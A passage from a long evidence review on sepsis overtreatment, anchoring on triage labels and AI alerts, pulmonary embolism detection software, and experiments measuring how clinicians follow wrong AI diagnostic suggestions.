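About a third of patients who receive broad-spectrum antibiotics for suspected sepsis in emergency departments probably have no bacterial infection. Shappell, Yu and Klompas (2025) reviewed the records of 600 such adults at seven US hospitals and put the share at 31.5% (*Frequency of Antibiotic Overtreatment and Associated Harms*). In an earlier review of 300 patients in Massachusetts, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues found 35% (*Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Patients Treated with Broad Spectrum Intravenous Antibiotics*). Bae, Smith and Monogue (2022) found 35.9% among 218 patients in one department (*A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics*).

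These reviewers could read culture results, scans and notes from the whole hospital stay, most of which the emergency doctor didn't have when deciding on treatment. Some of the treatment that proved unnecessary was still a reasonable choice at the time.

Viral infection was the most common alternative diagnosis in both of the larger reviews. Among the Massachusetts patients without a likely bacterial infection, it accounted for 28% of cases, followed by fluid overload or heart disease (9%), drug effects (9%) and low blood volume (7%). In the seven-hospital study, cancers and blood disorders made up 13% and digestive conditions such as bleeding and pancreatitis 12%, according to the *JC* review of the paper on St Emlyn's, an emergency-medicine blog.

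Doctors also make this mistake without software. In *Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis* (2025), Pandey, Knack and colleagues asked doctors at a Minneapolis hospital to estimate the chance that each of 2,484 critically ill patients had sepsis, within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival. The doctors put it at 50% or more for 560 patients, but 333 of these (59%) left hospital without a sepsis diagnosis. Overdiagnosis was more common in patients who were older or had low blood pressure, low oxygen or poor kidney function. Hart's patient was elderly, with low blood pressure and failing kidneys. Sepsis is easy to overdiagnose in such patients, and fluids are especially risky for them.

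The study relied on discharge codes, which can miss real cases of sepsis, so 59% may be too high. But in an earlier analysis of the same study, the doctors' estimates were more accurate than several standard scores and a machine-learning model.

### What the wrong treatment costs

In the seven-hospital study, 17.3% of patients had a possible complication of antibiotics within 90 days. The most common was infection with bacteria resistant to first-choice drugs, or carriage of them without illness (8.0%). Kidney injury affected 2.7% and *Clostridioides difficile* 2.0%. Among the 189 patients who probably had no bacterial infection, and so had little or nothing to gain from the drugs, about 28 (14.8%) had a possible complication. Other treatments or the patients' illnesses may have caused some of these complications.

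Unneeded antibiotics also tend to continue after the patient leaves the emergency department. Massachusetts patients who definitely had no bacterial infection took them for a median of three days, and those who were unlikely to have one took them for a median of seven. *Presence of bacterial infection and duration of antibiotic therapy* also reports a median of seven days among patients with no sign of bacterial disease. At 236 US hospitals, doctors seldom scaled back broad-spectrum antibiotics for suspected sepsis, according to CIDRAP's *Antibiotic de-escalation in sepsis patients is uncommon, US study finds*. Diagnostic momentum would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that ward doctors believed the original diagnosis. Cultures miss many infections, and a doctor who doubts the diagnosis may still finish the course to be safe.

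The harm from fluids depends on the patient. A person with a stomach virus may benefit from them, but a person with heart failure can get worse. The interviewee in Relias Media's article describes a doctor who mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and starts sepsis treatment. The admitting team probably continues it, and the patient waits longer for diuretics, the drugs that remove excess fluid. The woman with the embolism likewise waits longer for a drug that prevents clotting.

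Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm such delays cause. In the seven-hospital study, 9.0% of patients without a likely bacterial infection died in hospital, compared with 4.9% of those with one. After adjustment, their odds of death were 2.25 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 2.98). St Emlyn's suggests that the patients' underlying conditions probably explain much of this difference, with late diagnosis as a possible contributor. The comparison is based on about 17 deaths in one group and 20 in the other. The Massachusetts review found no such difference, although it included only 14 deaths. Neither study measured how long patients waited for the correct diagnosis.

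### How much of the harm comes from AI

These studies measure overtreatment under general sepsis policy, and none isolates the effect of AI. *Presence of bacterial infection and duration of antibiotic therapy* (2014) describes a department that used SIRS, a simple rule based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells, to screen patients. Of the 269 patients, 29.4% had no evidence of bacterial disease. The Massachusetts hospitals used electronic alerts, triage screening and order sets during the study period, but Shappell and colleagues did not compare patients with and without an alert.

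The randomised trials in the previous section come closer to answering this question. In the Saudi ward trial, visible alerts roughly doubled orders for intravenous fluids, but a three-item rule generated those alerts, not AI. At MetroHealth, where a predictive model generated the flags, overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about AI flags in emergency departments, although the pharmacist who reviewed the flagged charts may have caught false alarms that would have led to treatment elsewhere.

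In Hart's account, the software raised the alert, but the protocol and the charge nurse turned it into an order. A paper checklist could have started the same argument. AI that gives only a risk score could make such an argument harder to win, because a nurse can't see the reasons for the score. With a three-item rule, he can check each item and point out that one has another explanation.

### Teams that stop believing the alerts

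Frequent false alerts can also have the opposite effect. In the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, a co-author on the main TREWS study said that most earlier systems were wrong much more often than right, and that false alarms undermine confidence. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team, which cover more than sepsis, are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that it rigorously tests its monitoring tools and leaves decisions to care teams.

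The harm from ignoring a true sepsis alert depends on how soon someone notices the illness anyway. In the Minneapolis study, doctors initially thought sepsis unlikely in 48 of the 275 patients who had it, but by about an hour after arrival they had changed their minds about 25 of them. Abnormal blood and urine results seem to have helped. The 48 patients received antibiotics after a median of 48 minutes, compared with 38 minutes for the others, and the early misses had no clear effect on deaths once Pandey and colleagues adjusted for severity. These patients were in a four-bed resuscitation area with doctors close by, and sepsis could go unnoticed for much longer in a crowded waiting room.

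Alert fatigue and diagnostic momentum can affect the same patient. A nurse who has stopped believing the alerts may still start the bundle because the protocol requires it. The ward doctor, who doesn't know the nurse doubted the alert, then takes the running antibiotics as evidence of sepsis.

Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* that few studies examine how whole clinical teams behave when they use AI decision support. Studies of individual clinicians would not show how a team responds to a wrong sepsis alert.

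### Measuring the diagnoses that staff miss

Researchers do not appear to have measured how often staff miss another diagnosis after an AI sepsis flag. The main evaluations of these alerts focused on time to antibiotics, bundle compliance and deaths. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) name diagnostic anchoring as a risk to consider. They propose that hospitals link each alert in their records to what staff did next and what happened to the patient, but they present no new patient data.

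The most convincing study would silence alerts at random, as MetroHealth did, and compare how often and how quickly staff find embolisms, heart failure and other conditions with and without a visible alert. Hiding an alert that may be right is easiest to justify before a hospital adopts the software, when staff would not have seen it anyway.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 2% of flagged patients have an embolism, and that staff initially miss 20% of these when the flag is hidden and 30% when it is visible. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 590 patients with an embolism, and therefore about 29,000 flagged patients. The MetroHealth trial had 598 flagged patients, which would include about 12 with an embolism if 2% had one.

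Tests for competing diagnoses are a more practical outcome to measure because they are much more common than missed embolisms. If 20% of flagged patients had a CT of the lung arteries when the flag was hidden and 15% when it was visible, about 1,800 flagged patients would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also compare how often doctors tested lipase for pancreatitis or the blood marker of cardiac strain for heart failure. Fewer tests wouldn't necessarily harm patients, since most people whom doctors evaluate for an embolism don't have one, so researchers would need to follow patients for some weeks to see whether more clots were found late in the group with visible flags.

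A hospital unwilling to hide alerts could compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the software sends an alert at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 61 trigger an alert. A sudden drop in CT scans at 60 would suggest that the alert had led clinicians to look for fewer other diagnoses. This works only if staff cannot see scores below the threshold and nothing else, such as where patients wait, changes at 60.

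If the score responds to doctors' orders, a doctor who already suspects sepsis could raise a patient's score above the threshold by ordering cultures, which would bias the comparison. Using only the first score at triage avoids this problem. The result would still apply only to borderline patients, and staff might anchor more strongly on a score of 95 than on 61.

Hospitals can also compare the emergency diagnosis with the final one. In *Concordance Between Initial Presumptive and Final Adjudicated Diagnoses of Infection*, Hooper, Klippel and colleagues did this for patients from four emergency departments. Reading charts takes time, so Taylor, Palakshappa and Chou devised a measure of overtreatment that uses data already in electronic records. It counts patients without shock who received intravenous antibiotics within three hours but never met an official definition of sepsis. At 12 hospitals,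 it counted 22.5% of 113,764 patients with early signs of possible sepsis. Some of the patients counted probably had infections that needed antibiotics but had not damaged any organs, so the measure is better for tracking change within a hospital than for counting errors.

Comparing the first diagnosis with the discharge diagnosis misses the worst cases of diagnostic momentum, in which a wrong sepsis label lasts until the patient goes home. The two diagnoses agree, so the hospital counts the case as a success. To catch these cases, independent reviewers should read the full record without knowing whether staff saw a flag. They should also check return visits, since a patient discharged with a sepsis diagnosis may come back a week later with a pulmonary embolism.

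## What happens to the search for pulmonary embolism when a label or an AI flag comes first?

Emergency doctors at US Veterans Affairs hospitals tested breathless patients for pulmonary embolism less often when the triage note mentioned heart failure, and they diagnosed fewer embolisms during the visit. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) reports this finding from routine records. Nurses wrote the notes, not AI, but the study is the closest evidence from real departments on how a flag for one disease might affect the search for another.

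### Heart failure in the triage note

The study covered 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients who already had a diagnosis of heart failure and came in short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit based on what the patient said. In 4.1% of visits, the reason mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

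Ly and colleagues counted a patient as tested for embolism if staff ordered a D-dimer, a chest CT with contrast, a leg ultrasound or a scan comparing air and blood flow in the lungs. They adjusted for age, pulse, oxygen level, cancer, past clots, heart failure severity and other factors. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so the results don't simply reflect some doctors ordering more tests than others.

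| Adjusted result | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Tested for BNP, the blood marker of cardiac strain | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. The 30-day result helps to show whether the doctors were right to test less. Patients with the label had about as many embolisms as those without it, which suggests that the label delayed the diagnosis of clots that were already there. Less testing would have been sensible if they had had fewer.

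That reading assumes that an embolism present at the visit keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it. Some of the clots may have formed after the visit, and others may never have been diagnosed. The estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the labelled patients could have had anywhere from about a fifth fewer embolisms to about a third more.

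The evidence for delay comes from very few patients. Within 30 days, doctors diagnosed 43 embolisms in the labelled group, only two of them in the emergency department. In the other group they diagnosed 1,081, including 231 (21%) in the emergency department. At that rate, they would have diagnosed about nine of the 43 there, about seven more than they did. Chance alone would produce two or fewer only about once in 400 times.

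Even without the label, doctors made 79% of the diagnoses after the emergency visit. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

### Other explanations for the gap

The patients for whom nurses mentioned heart failure differed systematically from the others. Walsh-Blackmore, who reviewed the study for other emergency physicians, points out that they were less likely to have a fast pulse (13.7% against 21.2%) or recent cancer, both of which raise the suspicion of a clot. They were also more likely to have been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year (43.6% against 25.5%).

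Ly and colleagues adjusted for those differences but could not adjust for signs missing from their data. Coughing up blood or having one swollen leg suggests a clot, while swelling in both legs suggests heart failure. The nurse may also have known that a patient came in every few months with the same problem. If such clues had justified the doctors' lower suspicion, the labelled patients should have had fewer embolisms. The 30-day result gives no sign of this, although its interval is wide enough to include a modest difference.

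The doctors may have been influenced by what patients told them rather than by the note, and this is harder to rule out. A man who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the doctor the same thing. He may be wrong about the cause, so similar embolism rates at 30 days do not exclude this explanation. The doctor would still be anchoring, but on the patient's account, and removing the label from the screen would change little. For hospitals deciding how to display AI flags, whether doctors anchored on the note or the patient's account is the most important uncertainty in the study.

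Walsh-Blackmore also notes that some of the tests have other uses. Doctors order a chest CT with contrast for suspected cancer, for example, and fewer of the labelled patients had cancer. But doctors ordered more BNP tests for the labelled patients, so they were not simply doing less. They seem to have looked harder for heart failure and less hard for a clot.

Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. Walsh-Blackmore disagrees, arguing that triage staff should pass on what they know and that the problem is how doctors respond to it.

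### The same facts in a different order

Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, randomly assigned 39 emergency physicians in the Philadelphia area to read one of two versions of the same written case of pulmonary embolism. One version opened with familiar cues, such as recent surgery, "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same findings through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". Some physicians, also chosen at random, had only 62 seconds to read the case. All the physicians then gave their three most likely diagnoses.

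Thirty-two of the 39 physicians listed embolism, and the version they read affected whether they did so (P = 0.01). Of those 32, the ones who read the version with the cues first were more likely to put embolism at the top of their lists (odds ratio 13.6, 95% confidence interval 2.2 to 85.9), but the interval is so wide that the size of the effect is almost unknown. Time pressure did not significantly change whether physicians listed embolism, but those who listed it were more likely to rank it first when hurried.

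The cues in this experiment pointed to the correct diagnosis, so the results show that a suggestive opening can help doctors think of embolism. They do not show that a misleading opening makes doctors miss it. An AI flag that displays its reasons could have a similar effect, because it also selects a few findings and shows them first.

### Bias or missing knowledge?

Norman and colleagues argue that many of the errors others blame on bias come from missing knowledge. Monick and Zhang cite experiments by Norman's team and by Monteiro and colleagues in which doctors told to work fast were as accurate as those told to be thorough. If quick, intuitive thinking were the main source of error, the fast group should have been less accurate.

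*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes both sides of the dispute over whether diagnostic errors come from bias or gaps in knowledge. An investigation of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge, but critics reply that bias is hard to identify in retrospect. Some educators still favor the bias explanation, as in *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*.

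The two explanations, bias and flawed understanding, often apply to the same case. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* analysed how participants reasoned through exam questions and found signs of bias in 59% of items and flawed understanding in 61%, so at least a fifth of the items had both.

Gaps in knowledge cannot easily explain the Veterans Affairs result, because a doctor knows the same amount about embolism whatever the nurse types. But knowledge may determine which doctors resist a misleading label. Heart failure usually swells both legs and seldom causes sharp pain on breathing in, so a doctor who knows this has good reason to doubt that it explains the symptoms of the woman from the first section, whose left calf is swollen. Ly and colleagues also propose teaching doctors which findings distinguish similar conditions. Training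 doctors to notice their own biases is less promising, because *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes cognitive errors as hard to identify and equally hard to prevent.

### From a nurse's note to an AI flag

Neither Ly and colleagues nor Monick and Zhang studied AI. The Veterans Affairs result would apply to an AI flag only if the doctor saw the flag before forming a view and took it about as seriously as a nurse's note. Doctors who close alerts without reading them would not anchor on them, while those who trust software more than a nurse might anchor more strongly.

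The flag would also have to carry little information about the risk of embolism. If software could reliably distinguish heart failure from an embolism, doctors would be right to test less after a heart failure flag. A sepsis flag based on temperature and pulse cannot reliably distinguish sepsis from an embolism, because an embolism can also cause a mild fever and a fast pulse.

Even without AI, very little is known about the role of triage in pulmonary embolism, according to Osti, Maino and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation of Revised Simplified Geneva Score in Triage Nurse Evaluation*. A trial that hid sepsis flags at random, like the one outlined in the previous section, would directly measure how the flags affect testing for embolism.

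### Prompts before the scan

A prompt to consider embolism could counteract a misleading label. Kerstin de Wit, a professor of emergency medicine at Queen's University in Canada, developed PE Nudge, which uses symptoms, vital signs and medical history to flag patients at risk. She told Glauser that crowded departments, where doctors can't always examine patients fully, are "the perfect environment to overlook something like pulmonary embolism". She has validated the tool on past charts, but as of December 2025 her team had not found a hospital willing to connect it to live records, so its effect on doctors is unknown.

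Another model, PERFORM, uses a patient's health records over time. On past data, it predicted embolism better than the Wells score and the similar Geneva score, especially in outpatients, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Integration of ECG and Molecular Biomarkers in Pulmonary Embolism*. Better prediction would help only if doctors changed whom they tested.

Many embolism tools instead aim to prevent unnecessary scans. Low-risk patients wait for the scanner in the same line as those who need it urgently, according to *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool*. The scan carries a small risk of cancer from radiation and of kidney damage from the dye. Zhang, Rameau and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, gave these risks as a reason to calculate the Wells score automatically. A trial listed on Veeva combines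 a risk tool with nudges in ten emergency departments, partly to reduce CT orders that guidelines don't support.

Whether a prompt leads to useful scans depends on what doctors do next. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 breathless patients have an embolism, and that a prompt flags 16 of them along with 200 patients who don't have one. Suppose also that doctors would have scanned 13 of the 16 and 60 of the 200 anyway. If they scan everyone flagged, they find three more embolisms with 143 extra scans, or about 48 for each. If they first use the Wells score and D-dimer, and these rule out 100 of the 200 patients without an embolism, they find the same three with 43 extra scans, or about 14 for each.

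A prompt can influence the Wells score, because the score gives 3 points if the doctor thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis. In a common version, patients with more than 4 points go straight to CT, and the others have a D-dimer test first. A patient who scores only for a fast pulse has 1.5 points and needs a D-dimer. If a prompt persuades the doctor that embolism is the most likely cause, the same patient has 4.5 points and goes straight to CT.

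A sepsis flag can have the reverse effect by leading the doctor to think that embolism is not the most likely cause. But the woman with the swollen calf would still score 4.5 from her pulse and the signs in her leg, so anchoring on sepsis would not by itself stop her from getting the scan, as long as her doctor examined her leg and worked out the score. The greater danger is that he settles on sepsis so early because of the flag that he does neither.

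### Software that reads the scan

Once a doctor has ordered a CT of the lung arteries, different software can check the scan for clots. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied one such platform at eight sites of a US academic health system. When the platform detects a suspected clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. It also displays an orange alert and a preview of the key image, with the suspicious area highlighted. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue.

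According to *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), by late 2025 the FDA had cleared eight products to prioritise scans in this way, a narrower role than making the diagnosis. One of them, Aidoc's BriefCase, had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% in figures filed with the FDA. At those rates, if 10% of scans show a clot, about half of its alerts would be false.

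Northwell Health compared Aidoc's pulmonary embolism software with radiologists on 32,501 scans, and the two agreed in 97.8% of cases (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). Agreement was higher on negative scans (98.18%) than on positive ones (93.75%). These figures do not show who was right when the two differed.

The AI's accuracy varies between hospitals. A meta-analysis covered in AMJ's *AI Improves Pulmonary Embolism Detection* found that AI models did worse on scans from outside the datasets used to develop them. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese product on 600 patients at three hospitals in Xinjiang. Its sensitivity and specificity were both about 81%, lower than the radiologists'. When radiologists used the software's results,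 their sensitivity rose from about 89% to 95% and their specificity changed little.

That study probably overstates the benefit. The radiologists had already read each scan once without the software, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time partly because they had seen it before. The researchers also left out scans that experts could not agree on. They report 43 errors by the software, but their accuracy figures imply about 115.

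### Why radiologists came to reject fewer alerts

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans, about 63,000 of them taken after the AI software was introduced. Radiologists confirmed 84% of its alerts, and the share they rejected fell from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or checked them less carefully, which would be automation bias. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also make them reluctant to reject an alert.

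The study can't separate these explanations, but it provides some evidence against widespread deference to the software. The software flagged about 11% of scans. If radiologists had simply begun to accept alerts they would once have rejected, the share of scans they called positive should have risen by about two percentage points. That share was 10.1% before the software and 10.3% after. However, the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a small rise.

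The researchers also measured how often radiologists hovered over the highlighted image. Those who hovered for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the software most often, 91% of the time. Those who hovered for 8% of alerts and those who hovered for 45% both agreed about 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least ignored the software, while those who hovered most checked it closely and found reasons to reject it. Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of how carefully a radiologist considered an alert.

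Later scans are weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right. Among patients rescanned within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting an alert, 31% had a clot that both the radiologist and the software identified on the second scan. But few patients were rescanned, doctors had some reason to rescan them, and a clot could have formed between the scans. Clots can also disappear with treatment, so a clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong.

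### Time saved and effects on patients

Triage software moves flagged scans up the reading queue, which saves time only when other scans are waiting. At the University of Chicago, Thompson and colleagues compared 4,694 scans from before the software was introduced with 6,558 from after. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with an embolism fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer scans came in, it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. A computer simulation of the queue predicted a similar pattern.

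Errors in the recorded scan times, which staff entered by hand, weaken the Chicago figures. The researchers had to exclude 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original sample, because each scan was recorded as finishing after its report. Some of the remaining times may be wrong too.

Reporting time also depends on how the software presents its result. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which AI triage shortened reporting time for pulmonary embolism by an average of 12.3 minutes. Across all the conditions in that review, software that reordered the queue cut reporting time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification.

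In the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the software could seldom speed up diagnosis. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the software worked as a second reader. The average time from order to diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours.

Faster reports have not yet led to clear benefits for patients. In a Yale study covered in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), researchers compared 484 emergency patients with serious embolisms from before and after AI triage was introduced. They found no significant change in reporting time, time to treatment or length of stay. No patient in either group died, so the study could not show an effect on deaths. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found roughly unchanged death rates in a much larger group, but most of those patients did not have an embolism and had little to gain from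 faster detection.

An alert can also change treatment by bringing in specialists. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network whose software alerted a specialist team to embolisms and signs of strain on the heart. Transfers rose from 36 before the software to 72 in the first year and 75 in the second, while catheter procedures to remove clots rose from 10 to 18 and then 28. Some of these patients may have received treatment they would otherwise have missed, but the study had no comparison group, and more procedures do not necessarily mean better outcomes. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, a protocol by Gunning, Page and colleagues (2026), describes a planned UK study with a comparison group.

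### False alarms, missed clots and second diagnoses

A false alarm delays other patients by moving the flagged scan ahead of theirs. It also directs the radiologist to a spot marked as a suspected clot. In one of Tudi and colleagues' examples, the software mistook lymph nodes near the lung arteries for an embolism. If the radiologist accepts such an alert, the patient may receive drugs that prevent clotting, which can cause serious bleeding, and the doctor may stop looking for the real cause of the breathlessness. Experiments that show readers deliberately wrong AI results measure how often they accept such errors.

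When the software misses a clot, flagged scans move ahead of that scan in the queue. The lack of an alert may also reassure the radiologist. In the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the software missed about 15% of the embolisms that radiologists reported. That figure excludes clots that both the software and the radiologist missed, which count as agreement.

For the same reason, radiologists' 97% agreement with negative results is weak evidence that they checked carefully. Very few unflagged scans contain a clot, so a radiologist who never questioned a negative result would still be right nearly every time.

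Even a correct alert can lead a radiologist to miss other abnormalities. Radiologists call the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality "satisfaction of search". A CT of the lung arteries may also show pneumonia, a tumour or fluid from heart failure, but embolism software is not designed to detect all of these. Kitanovski, Buetow and colleagues (2025) note in *Value assessment of augmentative artificial intelligence for assessment of pulmonary emboli* that such tools are often narrow in scope.

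The clot may not be the reason the patient came to hospital. Of the embolisms that radiologists diagnosed in Chicago after the software was introduced, 19% were in the smallest arteries that the reports distinguished and 14% were old. A small or old clot may be real without explaining a new fever or severe breathlessness. If the doctor treats the clot and looks no further, a patient who also has pneumonia could go without antibiotics.

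The studies of triage software described here did not measure how often an alert for a clot leads radiologists to miss something else on the scan. To find out, a hospital could hide alerts at random and ask independent radiologists to reread the scans that showed a clot, looking for other findings. If the original radiologists missed more cases of pneumonia or cancer when they could see the alert, the software would be drawing their attention away from those conditions.

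## Do clinicians follow AI when its diagnosis is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians who see a wrong AI diagnosis make more mistakes than those who see a correct one. It is harder to say how many of those mistakes the AI caused, because doctors working alone often make the same ones.

### A biased model for breathless patients

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, and in three of those the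 researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. If those effects held in practice, a model that was biased for more than about one patient in five would reduce accuracy overall.

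About half the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With the ordinary model, accuracy rose by 4.4 points for participants who saw heatmaps and 2.9 points for those who didn't. With the biased model, a heatmap could show that the prediction was based on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an old patient, but clinicians did not recover the lost accuracy. Jabbour argues that this is because a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey.

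Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test with 259 clinicians, also on acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, and seeing inaccurate predictions made them significantly less accurate. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy to 55%, which was not significantly different from accuracy without AI. However, it also led to more false negatives, in which clinicians did not treat a condition the patient had. This increase occurred among clinicians new to AI but not among those with experience of it. The newcomers may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance, which would be automation bias by omission.

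### Wrong and missing prompts on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

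| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are the largest effects in the experiments described here, but they are not differences between reading with AI and reading without it. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the gap includes both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

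In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The sample was small and the researchers had chosen cases with many AI errors, but the gaze data suggest that the readers searched less thoroughly, rather than simply seeing the cancers and dismissing them.

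People may not defer to AI any more than to colleagues. In another experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert. This makes it more plausible that doctors would respond to an AI flag much as they seem to have responded to the nurses' notes in the Veterans Affairs study.

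### Flawed advice from language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could use their usual references and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the original suggestions, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

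Physicians given the original advice chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Physicians given the flawed advice also scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, a measure that included the supporting evidence and the choice of next steps as well as the diagnosis.

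These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, accuracy in those fell to between 54% and 62%, so the physicians were still right more often than wrong. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the problem, only that training did not prevent it.

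A Spanish experiment was closer to a real consultation and used mistakes the AI itself made. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians each spoke to 20 simulated patients with conditions that are hard to diagnose. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses while the physician was still asking questions. In the other 120, it ran in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

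The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations (38%). Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. Most of the agreement with visible suggestions would probably have occurred anyway, but a study that showed every suggestion might have reported that physicians followed wrong advice more than half the time.

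Seeing the suggestion can explain only the 16.5-point gap, which was not statistically significant. Researchers would need about 140 consultations with a wrong suggestion in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and more if some physicians were consistently more suggestible than others.

The assistant also helped physicians include the correct diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The benefit came mainly from the harder cases, and in the easiest quarter accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant. That pattern is uncertain because Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how physicians did without AI. A case that physicians happened to get wrong unaided would look both hard and improved by the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues also have a link to the company that makes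 the assistant.

### Whether giving reasons helps

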